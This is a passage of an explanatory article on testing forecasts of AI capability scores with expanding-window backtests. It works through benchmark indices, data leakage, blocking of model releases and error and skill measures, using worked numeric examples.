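# Expanding-window backtesting for forecasts of AI capabilities

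## Model releases as data, and what a backtest is

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data. The tester picks a past date, fits the method to the information available then, and compares its forecasts with what happened next. An expanding-window backtest, which econometricians call recursive, repeats this from successively later dates, each time fitting the method to all the data from the start of the record up to that date. For AI capabilities, the observations are models such as GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, each with a release date and some test scores, and the method forecasts the scores of the next models.

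People forecast AI capabilities because some decisions have to be made before the capabilities arrive. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and can plausibly credit AI for the speed-up. Anthropic needs a forecast to decide whether it expects such progress, and it needs some idea of how wrong that forecast may be to apply the threshold sensibly. The forecast may be quite wrong. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when AI will manage software tasks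 that take a person a month, they got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, which doesn't account for a possible change in the trend.

### Scores, dates and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the model has to fix real problems in the code of open-source software projects. The score depends on the tools, prompts and computing budget as well as the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this benchmark with a deliberately simple set-up and got about 33%, while the best public set-up known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Elicitation is the effort to close such gaps.

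Sources date model releases differently. Kwa and colleagues use the day a laboratory first announced the model, while Pimpale and colleagues use the day of its official public release. The research organisation Epoch AI lists a model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under 25 January 2024. A two-month difference hardly affects a six-year trend, but it matters a good deal when testing forecasts a few months ahead.

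Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase gives a roughly similar improvement. Raw totals are misleading because developers often train a small model on more data than is efficient, to make it cheap to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore use "scaled" FLOP, the least compute that would have produced an equally good model under a standard formula for efficient training. A larger problem is that developers no longer publish training compute for most of the best models, so release date is used instead. Release date reflects improvements in both compute and algorithms over time, although it doesn't itself cause better performance.

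### The frontier as a running record

Forecasters mostly care about the best model available at a given time. The frontier is the set of models that each scored strictly higher than every model released before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this set "SOTA on release", where SOTA means "state of the art".

Many important releases are not in the record. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index in October 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that two other models tied for first, so Argon is not in the record on that index, though it might be on some other measure. The record can also be ordered by training compute instead of time, so that a model counts if no model trained with less compute scored higher.

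### Four capability metrics

A single benchmark covers a narrow skill for a short period, so researchers try to summarize a model's general ability in one number. Four such numbers recur in the backtests.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The Elo system, familiar from chess, turns those results into ratings. The ratings have no ceiling, but they depend on the pool of competitors, so a forecast Elo for next year has to be read as relative to today's models, as Pimpale and colleagues point out.

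**The first principal component, or PC-1,** is calculated from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most, and that sum is PC-1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number can capture much of the difference between them. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that PC-1 accounts for around 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. PC-1 stops rising once models have reached the ceiling on every benchmark in the table. It partly overlaps with Elo. Among the models that Pimpale and colleagues studied, R² between the two was 0.74, where R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line or curve accounts for.

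**The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.** Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index of 41 benchmarks on a single scale. It needs no model to have taken every test, provided that enough models have taken several. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the capability of model *m* (its ECI), D is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the C's, D's and α's together, then fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In November 2026 it changed the estimation method, so comparing older and newer values requires some care. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) explains the change. Claude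 Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

**METR's time horizon.** METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and ran each model on them several times. For each model they then fitted a curve of the same shape as Epoch's:

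$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, came out at 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, with a doubling on average every 207 days. The number does not mean that the AI works for 110 minutes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is a measure of how hard the tasks are, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people do.

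Forecasters plot the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and draw a straight line, which treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to doubt that doublings are equal. In results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely rises as the time humans need goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend could look fast for a while only because the models' time horizons were passing through the 2 to 30 minute range.

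### How releases differ from a monthly series

Much of the practice of backtesting comes from economics, where a typical series has one figure per month, released on a known schedule. Model releases are much messier. The examples here come from Epoch AI's table of ECI scores as of 1 September 2026, before the change of method.

Records are set at irregular intervals. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for 16 days before o3 beat it. So forecasting the next record can mean forecasting two weeks or a year ahead, and the forecaster does not know which.

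There are also very few frontier data points. Of the roughly 230 releases in the table, only 18, counting from GPT-4 in March 2023, set a new overall record. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models to cover six years. Which releases count as records can also be largely a matter of chance. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, with scores of 136.6 and 135.8, and only o1-mini counts as a record, even though the margins of error are several times wider than the difference.

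The observations are also not independent. Thirteen of the 18 records belong to OpenAI, and Alibaba released six sizes of its Qwen2.5-Coder model on a single day, with scores from 87 to 119. Models from one laboratory, and especially from one family, share training data and methods, so a forecast that is wrong about one of them is likely to be wrong about the others in the same direction. Six such releases therefore provide less evidence than six unrelated ones.

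Benchmark scores also have a ceiling that affects forecasts, whereas unemployment, though also a percentage, never gets close to 100%. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve, flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A straight line through the steep part soon passes 100%. A forecaster who starts on the flat part at the bottom has almost nothing to go on, since very different models all score about zero.

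Leading models can pass through the steep part quickly. In its account of its method, Epoch AI estimates that a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, ARC-AGI can distinguish between leading models for about a year, and WeirdML for about two and a half years.

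After that, somebody has to write a harder test, and the old series ends. Ho, Denain and colleagues built the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from which the ECI grew, largely to get around this problem. METR's time horizon was also meant to outlast single benchmarks, but by May 2026 METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update added far longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Unlike a statistical office, which does not usually skip a month because it is busy, METR skips some releases for lack of staff time. It also cautions readers against treating its list as a complete record of the best models.

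### Fitting the past and predicting the next release

In-sample fit is how closely a line or curve matches the data used to draw it. It nearly always overstates how well the line or curve will predict new data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted straight lines to their frontier models' Elo and PC-1 scores, plotting each against date and against compute, and every line had an R² above 0.91. Those values measure only the fit to models they already had. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every past point and still predict the next ones badly.

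The same thing happens with a plain straight line. Take the first five of the 18 records in Epoch AI's table, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The least-squares line through them comes within 1.5 points of every score and rises 2.3 points a year. Extend it to 12 September 2024, and it gives 129.2. On that day OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6, so the forecast was 7.4 points too low. (This is an unkind date to choose. OpenAI's o1 models were the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they began a faster trend. But forecasters in June 2024 did not get to choose a kinder one.)

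Cross-validation is the usual way to check a method on data it has not seen. It splits the observations at random into groups, then predicts each group with the method fitted to all the others. This works well for unrelated observations, such as patients in a trial. It goes wrong with dated releases because the random split puts models released *after* the one being predicted into the training data.

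If we leave out only o1-mini and fit the same kind of straight line to the other 17 records, the line gives 137.4 for September 2024, an error of only 0.8 points. The error is small because 12 of those records came out after o1-mini, and they pull the slope up to 13.6 points a year, a pace nobody could have estimated from the data available in June 2024. Filling a gap between known points is much easier than extending a line past the last one. Quoting 0.8 points as the likely error of a real forecast would have understated it by a factor of nine.

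Splitting models at random into fitting and test sets is fine when the question doesn't involve time. Ho and colleagues wanted to convert their capability scores into METR time horizons, so they fitted the conversion on a random 60% or so of the models, checked it on the rest, and got an R² of 0.85. That is a reasonable test of whether two existing scales agree, but it doesn't estimate how well the conversion would hold for models released a year later.

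A backtest also holds data back, but splits it by date. The forecaster chooses a date, called the forecast origin, fits the forecast using only data from before it, and tests the forecast on what came after. The line from June 2024 follows this rule in its choice of models, but not completely, because Epoch calculated those five scores from benchmark results collected up to September 2026.

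## How to build an expanding-window backtest from model releases

The June 2024 line was one forecast from one origin, so its 7.4-point error may owe as much to that date as to the method. An expanding-window backtest makes forecasts from a whole series of origins. The procedure is:

1. Sort the models by release date, dating each score by the exact version of the model that earned it.
2. Set a minimum training set, made up of the earliest models. The first forecast origin comes right after the last of them.
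3. Fit the method to the training set.
4. Forecast the scores of the models in the next test block.
5. Score the forecasts against what those models actually got.
6. Add the block to the training set and move the origin to the end of the block.
7. Refit the whole method and go back to step 4, until no releases remain.

The errors from all the blocks then go into a summary figure such as the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

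Step 1 is easy to get wrong because developers keep updating models under the same name. In a table of AI agents' scores, Pimpale and colleagues list a version of GPT-4 Turbo whose full name includes the date 9 April 2024, but they give its release date as 6 November 2023, when the first version came out. They didn't use that table for their backtest, but if they had, the training set for a January 2024 forecast origin would have included a score that nobody could have obtained until April.

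The minimum training set in step 2 can contain fewer usable data points than models. For their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models from a public leaderboard by date into four nearly equal parts. The first part, which is the first training set, has about ten models. Only four of those set a new record for Elo rating, counting just the best model of each day, so a line for the frontier has to be fitted to four points.

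Step 4 is slightly unrealistic because the tester puts the next models' real release dates into the formula, and a forecaster in January wouldn't know them. The backtest therefore checks forecasts of the form "a model released on this date will score this much", but not whether anyone could have predicted the date.

### Eight quarters, worked through

An invented capability index has one value per quarter: 100, 102, 104, 106, 110, 114, 118, 122. It rises by 2 points a quarter up to quarter 4 and by 4 points after that, with no noise. The forecasting method is a straight line fitted by least squares, with a minimum training set of four quarters and test blocks of one quarter.

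The first line goes exactly through 100, 102, 104 and 106, so it gives 108 for quarter 5. The actual index is 110. The tester adds this value and refits, which raises the slope from 2 to 2.4. The new line gives 111.6 for quarter 6, against an actual 114. The table shows the remaining forecasts and those from two other schemes.

| Quarter | Actual value | Expanding window | Rolling window of four | Line fitted once, after quarter 4 |
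|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | 114 | 111.6 | 112 | 110 |
| 7 | 118 | 115.6 | 117 | 112 |
| 8 | 122 | 119.7 | 122 | 114 |
| RMSE | | 2.28 | 1.50 | 5.48 |

Every expanding-window forecast is too low. The line gets steeper with each refit, from 2 points a quarter to 2.4, 2.7 and finally 3.0, but the true pace since quarter 4 has been 4 points a quarter. The slope stays too low because the training set still includes the slow early quarters. Ordinary noise would make some forecasts too high and others too low, so a run of errors in the same direction suggests that the trend has changed.

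### Expanding, rolling and fixed schemes

The three schemes in the table have standard names in econometrics. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, call them recursive, rolling and fixed. All three use the same least-squares formula for the coefficients at origin *t*:

$$\hat\beta_t=\Big(\sum_s x_s x_s'\Big)^{-1}\sum_s x_s\,y_s$$

Here *y* is the score and *x* holds the inputs, which for the invented series are a constant and the number of the quarter. The schemes differ only in which observations go into the sums. If *R* is the size of the first training set, then *s* runs

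- from 1 to *t* in the recursive scheme (the expanding window),
- from *t* − *R* + 1 to *t* in the rolling scheme,
- from 1 to *R* in the fixed scheme, whatever *t* is.

West and McCracken treat the schemes separately because the right statistical test of the forecast errors depends on which one the forecaster used.

A rolling window of four quarters does better on the invented series because it drops older data. Its slope rises from 2 to 2.6, 3.4 and 4. By the last origin, the window holds only 106, 110, 114 and 118, which lie on the new line, so the forecast for quarter 8 is exact. The fixed line is never refitted to the new pace, and its forecasts fall short by 2, 4, 6 and then 8 points.

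An expanding-window backtest is one kind of "rolling-origin" test, a term that means only that the forecast origin moves forward. In a fixed-origin test, the tester makes all the forecasts from one date. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that a fixed origin yields only one forecast at each horizon, and that the result may reflect some peculiarity of the period that followed. They also note that it is quick, and that it guards well against leaks when competition organisers keep the test data secret.

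These choices got little formal attention before Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000). Tashman observed that researchers had studied which series to forecast and how to measure error, but not how to set up the test, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. For a single series, he advised using rolling origins and several test periods, and recalibrating the coefficients at each origin.

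Recalibrating a method means refitting its coefficients, while updating means feeding it new observations and leaving the coefficients alone. A line that depends only on the date has nothing to update, but a method that adds the average past gain to the latest value can be updated each quarter. If the tester calculates the average gain only once, from the first four quarters of the invented series, it is 2, and the forecasts are 108, 112, 116 and 120, each 2 points too low. Recalculating the gain at each origin from all the data so far reduces the RMSE from 2.00 to 1.47.

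Refitting matters less when there is plenty of data. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten forecasting models, and combinations of them, on tens of thousands of retail sales series, keeping only daily series with more than two years of history and weekly series with more than three. Refitting less often took considerably less computing and did little harm to accuracy. Another week of sales hardly changes a model fitted to years of them, but adding a fifth frontier model to four can change the slope a good deal, as the 110 did in quarter 5. Refitting a line takes no noticeable computing time, so there is no reason to skip it.

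### Leaving one out, and looking further ahead

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each quarter with a line fitted to the other seven. On the invented series, its RMSE is 1.64, compared with 2.28 for the expanding window using the same kind of line. The leave-one-out figure includes quarters 1 to 4, which the expanding window doesn't predict. On quarters 5 to 8 alone, leave-one-out's RMSE is even lower, at 1.37.

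Quarter 6 shows the difference between the two procedures most clearly. A line fitted to the other seven quarters gives 114.3, which is almost exactly right, because the fit includes quarters 7 and 8. The real forecast, made in quarter 5, was 111.6. For quarter 8, both procedures give 119.7, because leaving out the last quarter of a series is the same as forecasting it.

The horizon makes a bigger difference. Three quarters ahead, the expanding window forecasts 112 for quarter 7 and 116.4 for quarter 8, while the actual index values were 118 and 122, giving an RMSE of 5.80. If the slope is too low by 2 points a quarter, the forecast is 2 points too low after one quarter and 6 points too low after three, so the error from a one-quarter test does not show how accurate a forecast three quarters ahead will be. The rolling window is hardly better at this horizon, with an RMSE of 5.43, because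 its data include none of the faster growth at the first origin and only one quarter of it at the second.

Longer horizons also yield fewer forecasts. In West and McCracken's set-up, *N* observations with a first training set of *R* give *N* − *R* − τ + 1 forecasts at a horizon of τ periods. Eight quarters of data with a first training set of four therefore give four forecasts one quarter ahead, two forecasts three quarters ahead, and one forecast a year ahead.

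### When the expanding window is the better choice

The invented series puts the expanding window at a disadvantage. It has a sharp change of trend and no noise, which is the best possible case for discarding old data. A window of only two quarters would do better still, with an RMSE of 1.00, because two points are enough to determine the new trend. Real scores contain errors, which make estimates from a short window unreliable.

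Suppose instead that the index rises steadily by 2 points a quarter, but the score for quarter 7 is 3 points too high. A line fitted to the last four quarters gives the latest value a weight of 1, so its forecast for quarter 8 is also 3 points too high. A line fitted to all seven quarters gives the latest value a weight of 4/7, so its forecast is 1.7 points too high.

More generally, let the true trend be a straight line and let each score have an independent error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of a forecast one period ahead, from a line fitted to *n* evenly spaced scores, is

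$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{4n+2}{n(n-1)}\right)$$

The 1 stands for the noise in the new score, which no method can predict, and the rest comes from errors in the fitted line. The typical error is the square root of the sum, which is 2.45σ for a window of two releases, 1.58σ for four, 1.27σ for eight and 1.10σ for twenty. A rolling window of four stays at 1.58σ, while an expanding window improves with every release. Over the example's four origins, the rolling window's typical error would be about 11% larger than the expanding window's.

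An expanding window suits a series that is short, noisy and stable, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend it for small datasets. There are few frontier records for AI models, and their scores have wide margins of error. But it is doubtful that the series is stable, because the reasoning models of late 2024 started a faster trend. Hewamalage and colleagues describe one compromise, which is to start with an expanding window while data are scarce and switch to a rolling window later.

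The tester needs to set the length of a rolling window in advance. On the invented series, trying every length and reporting the best would select the two-quarter window, which is also the most sensitive to noise. An expanding window has no length to choose, which is an advantage when there are only a dozen or so data points to base the choice on.

Expanding windows make a method look worse than it is, according to research on continuous data streams that Hewamalage and colleagues mention. The average error includes early forecasts made from small training sets. In the stable example, the typical error falls from 1.58σ at the first origin to 1.31σ at the fourth, so the average over all four overstates the error of a forecast made today with all the data. It is sensible to report the error at each origin as well as the average.

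### Refitting every part of the method

A forecasting method for AI capabilities usually has several fitted parts, and step 7 applies to all of them. In one method that Pimpale and colleagues tested, a straight line predicts the frontier's PC-1, the summary of benchmark scores, from the release date. An S-shaped curve then converts PC-1 into a score on one benchmark. The tester must use only the training set to compute the weights in PC-1, identify the frontier models, and fit the line and the curve.

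Anything the tester calculates once from the full dataset lets later information into earlier forecasts, which statisticians call data leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this happens easily in backtests with a moving origin, because observations pass from the test set into the training set and the same code often handles both. They give smoothing or rescaling a series before splitting it as typical examples.

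Such a leak can look harmless, as the invented series shows. Suppose the tester first smooths the index by replacing each value except the first and last with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Quarter 4 becomes 106.7 instead of 106 because the average includes the 110 from quarter 5. The line through the first four quarters now gives 108.7 for quarter 5, and the error falls by a third, from 2 points to 1.3, because the training data already included information from quarter 5.

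PC-1 also needs to be recalculated in each window, because adding later models to the table changes its weights and therefore the PC-1 of every earlier model. Pimpale and colleagues did this using only the data available by then. When they tested how well PC-1 predicts a benchmark, they also left that benchmark out of PC-1 so that the predictor didn't include the score being predicted. With six benchmarks and three windows, this required 18 versions of PC-1.

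The list of frontier models can also depend on later releases, though this is less obvious. If the list is ordered by training compute, a later model can remove an earlier one. This can't happen if the list is ordered by release date, as long as the scores don't change. Among the first ten models in the data of Pimpale and colleagues, Yi-34B-Chat from late 2023 has the highest score on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro, 0.41. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B came out about three months later, was trained with slightly less compute and scored 0.45. A compute-ordered list made from the full table would therefore leave Yi-34B-Chat out of the first training set because of a model that did not yet exist.

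Recalculating everything still doesn't recreate the past completely, because sources revise and add to old scores after the fact.

### Blocks by number or by calendar

With one value per quarter, the test blocks choose themselves. With model releases, the tester can put the same number of models in each block or make each block cover the same length of time. Pimpale and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers. Dividing their 38 models into groups of 10, 10, 9 and 9 gives these blocks:

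| Part | Models | Release dates | Approximate span | New records on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 10 | March 2023 to January 2024 | 9 months | 5 |
| First test block | 10 | January to April 2024 | 3 months | 1 |
| Second test block | 9 | April to June 2024 | 2 months | 2 |
| Third test block | 9 | June to September 2024 | 3 months | 1 |

Giving each block the same number of models makes the blocks equally informative about models in general, and no block is short of models. But the time a block covers then depends on how fast developers release models. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. A block of ten of their models therefore covers two years at the 2023 rate and six months at the 2026 rate. When the ten main Chinese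 developers are included, the outlet counts at least 42 flagship models between New Year and 22 September 2026, so a block of ten covers about two months.

Other counts also show that releases are becoming more frequent. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the average release cycle of American and Chinese models since April at 44 days, a third of its previous length, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). In November, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

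Blocks with equal numbers of models become easier to forecast over time. Later blocks cover shorter periods, so their models are released closer to the forecast origin, and errors would tend to shrink even if the method hadn't improved. A drop in error from the first block to the last may therefore reflect only more frequent releases, rather than more predictable AI progress.

Blocks of equal length keep the horizon constant, but their contents vary widely. GPT-4 held the Epoch Capabilities Index record for so long that calendar quarters would give three consecutive blocks with no new record in 2023. Calendar blocks are still usually the better choice because most forecasts are about a date ("by the end of next year"), as long as the tester reports how many models and records each block contains.

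### Releases on the same day and from the same family

Releases also come in clusters. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) describes that week, relaying a CNBC report. If a block ended on that Wednesday, the backtest would forecast GPT-6 Astra one day ahead, using a training set that included models hardly anyone had had time to test.

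Models released on the same day always belong in the same block, because any order among them is arbitrary. 新智元 reports that on 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so all three go in one block. Splitting the data after a fixed number of models can break this rule. In the data of Pimpale and colleagues, the twentieth and twenty-first models are the two sizes of Google's Gemma 1.1, which share a release date. A cut after the twentieth puts one in the training set and the other in the test block.

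The definition of the frontier also has to cover models released on the same date. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as a frontier model unless a model with an earlier date scored higher. Read literally, this puts all three sizes of Llama 2 on the Elo frontier. Meta released them on the same day in July 2023, and the largest beat the other two by 30 and 56 points. Keeping only the highest-scoring model from each date avoids this.

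Families released over several months are harder to handle. Of the ten models in the first test block, four are sizes of Qwen1.5 and three belong to the Gemma family, so the block provides much less evidence than ten unrelated models would. A tester could keep only the strongest model from each family in each block, but that would shrink the sample. Statisticians working with correlated data sometimes discard the observations closest to the test set, but with only 38 models, there are few to spare.

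### Blocks without a frontier model

To measure how well a method forecasts the frontier, a tester scores only its forecasts for frontier models. Of the 28 models in the three test blocks, four set a new record on MMLU-Pro. Pimpale and colleagues ignore any block without a frontier model.

Frontier test blocks are empty more often than one might expect. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, a DeepSeek model from January 2024 scored 0.51, and none of the 28 later models beat it. When the models are sorted by release date, all three test blocks are therefore empty, and MuSR is excluded from the frontier result.

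Ignoring such blocks favours methods that always forecast progress. A straight line through the MuSR records up to January 2024 would reach between 0.55 and 0.59 by late September, depending on how the tester treats ties, but the best score was still 0.51. A backtest that checks the line only when a new record arrives would never count this error of 4 to 8 percentage points.

Alternatively, a backtest can score forecasts of the frontier on fixed dates, comparing each forecast with the best result achieved by the end of that quarter. Quarters without progress then count the same as any others. But one outstanding model can remain the best for several quarters in a row, so the number of comparisons overstates the amount of evidence.

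### What horizon the blocks test

The length of a test block also sets the forecast horizon, often unintentionally. In a three-month block, the first model may be released a day after the origin and the last three months after, with an average of about six weeks. The block's RMSE combines the errors from all these horizons. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test windows lasted only two months and that they have little evidence about longer periods. Their published forecasts for January 2026, however, reach more than a year past the newest model in their data.

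To test forecasts a year ahead, the tester has to fit the method at the origin, skip the releases of the following months, and score only models that came out about a year later. The skipped models join the training set at later origins, but the gap quickly reduces the number of possible origins. The records on the Epoch Capabilities Index described earlier run from March 2023 to September 2026, or about 42 months. Setting aside a year for the first training set and a year for the horizon leaves 18 months, enough for six or seven quarterly origins. Neighbouring forecast periods then share nine of their twelve months, so one unexpected jump in the trend would make several forecasts inaccurate at once.

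## What prediction fidelity means and how it is scored

Prediction fidelity is how closely forecasts made using only information available at the time match the scores models later get. It has several parts, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. A method's errors may be small or large, and they may fall on both sides of the actual scores or all on one side. It may do better or worse than other methods, and that ranking can hold for future forecasts even if every method's errors turn out larger than the backtest suggested. If the forecaster gave a range as well as a best guess, the range may contain the actual score as often as claimed, or it may be too narrow.

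### Size and direction

Write *y* for the observed score, *ŷ* for the forecast and *n* for the number of forecasts. The two basic measures are

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}\qquad\qquad \text{mean signed error}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

RMSE is the typical size of a miss, in the same units as the score. It squares each miss before averaging, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same size. The mean signed error is the average of the actual score minus the forecast, so it is positive if the forecasts were too low on average and negative if they were too high.

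In the eight-quarter example, the expanding-window line was too low by 2.0, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.3 points, giving an RMSE of 2.28 and a mean signed error of 2.27. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors, so consistent underestimation accounts for more than 99% of it. If the same four errors had alternated in sign, the RMSE would still be 2.28, but the mean signed error would be close to zero. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a method can be very accurate and still overestimate more often than it underestimates.

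The mean signed error can also hide a run of errors with the same sign. Errors of 2, 2, −2 and −2 average to zero, even though the method was slow to adjust when a trend sped up and again when it slowed down. It's best to list the errors in date order. A short run can still occur by chance. If errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, four in a row would share a sign one time in eight.

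Some testers use the median error instead of RMSE. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores and reports a median absolute error of 4.6 points, because a few large misses would dominate the mean. The median describes a typical prediction fairly, but half of the errors are larger, and the median is the same whether those are 6 points or 60. The large misses may be the ones that matter to someone planning around a dangerous capability.

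The choice of measure also affects which forecast scores best. Squared error favours forecasting the mean outcome, while absolute error favours the median, and the mean and median differ when the possible outcomes are skewed. Percentage errors are poorly suited to most capability metrics. They make sense only if zero means "none", and the zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary, so it isn't meaningful to call a 7-point miss at 137 "a 5% error".

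### Baselines and skill

An RMSE of 2.28 is hard to judge by itself. It would be excellent on an index that jumps around by 20 points a quarter and poor on one that hardly moves. So testers compare it with the error of a baseline, a rule so simple that any serious method ought to beat it. The usual comparison is a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{MSE of the method}}{\text{MSE of the baseline}}$$

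MSE is the mean squared error, which is the square of RMSE. A skill of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than the baseline, and a negative value means they were worse.

The simplest baseline repeats the last value. On a series that wanders at random, no method can beat it except by luck, but on a rising series it is always behind. Another rule repeats the last step, so if the index has just gone from 110 to 114, the forecast is 118. A third, which the University of New Mexico's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* calls the drift method, adds the average past step to the latest value. (Taking that average from all eight quarters would be a leak, and would cut the RMSE from 1.47 to 0.86.)

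The table compares these rules with the two fitted lines on quarters 5 to 8. The last column shows the RMSE to expect if every score, past and future, also contained an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Method | RMSE | Mean signed error | Skill against last value | Expected RMSE with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Repeat the last step | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 5.0 |
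| Drift | 1.47 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 3.5 |
| Line, expanding window | 2.28 | 2.27 | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Line, rolling window of four | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 3.5 |

The expanding-window line has a skill of 0.68 against a baseline that repeats the last value, but −4.2 against one that repeats the last step. A fitted line looks skilful on any rising series if the baseline never rises, so a skill score for AI capabilities means little unless the baseline includes some growth.

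The last-step rule beats both fitted lines, but it is a rolling window of two quarters, and a window that short does well here because the series has no noise. With noise, the rule doubles the error in the latest value and adds the error in the one before, and it drops from first place to last. The expanding-window line becomes more accurate than the rule once the noise exceeds about 1 point. With noise, drift does about as well as the fitted lines and requires only an average, which makes it a good baseline for frontier scores.

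Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a perfect skill score is often unattainable for reasons the forecaster can't control. In the noisy version of the example, someone who knew the true trend exactly would still have a skill of only about 0.83 against a forecast that repeats the last value, because nobody can predict the noise in the next value.

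Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The expected skill of one against the other ought to be zero, but over *N* forecasts it is

$$1-\frac{N}{N-2}$$

The bias is −0.02 with 100 forecasts, −0.2 with 12, and −1 with four. It arises because the baseline's error is in the denominator, so the ratio becomes very large when that error is small by chance. The distortion is serious for backtests on frontier models, which often have between four and a dozen outcomes. The plain difference between the two mean squared errors doesn't have this bias, and reporting it as well takes no extra work.

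### Ranking the methods

For a tester who only wants to choose a method, how the methods rank by error matters more than the size of the errors. That ranking can be fragile, as the last-step rule shows. Hewamalage and colleagues cite evidence that different error measures agree on the consistently best methods when the sample is large, but a dozen frontier models is not a large sample. They also describe counting how often a method beats the baseline. The expanding-window line beats the last value four times out of four, but against the last step it ties once and loses three times.

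Zeng and Papailiopoulos separately report how well forecasts rank the models. Their completed scores preserve 92.1% of the pairwise rankings of models on the same benchmark, allowing a five-point margin. A company choosing between two models may care more about that figure than about the 4.6 points. But forecasts that were all 20 points too low would preserve the order perfectly, so a good ranking doesn't show when a model will cross a threshold.

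### Honest uncertainty

Forecasters often give an interval, such as "between 105 and 111, with 90% confidence". Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{l_i\le y_i\le u_i\}$$

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and the bracketed term is 1 if the outcome falls inside it and 0 if not. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should have a coverage of about 90%, and lower coverage means overconfidence.

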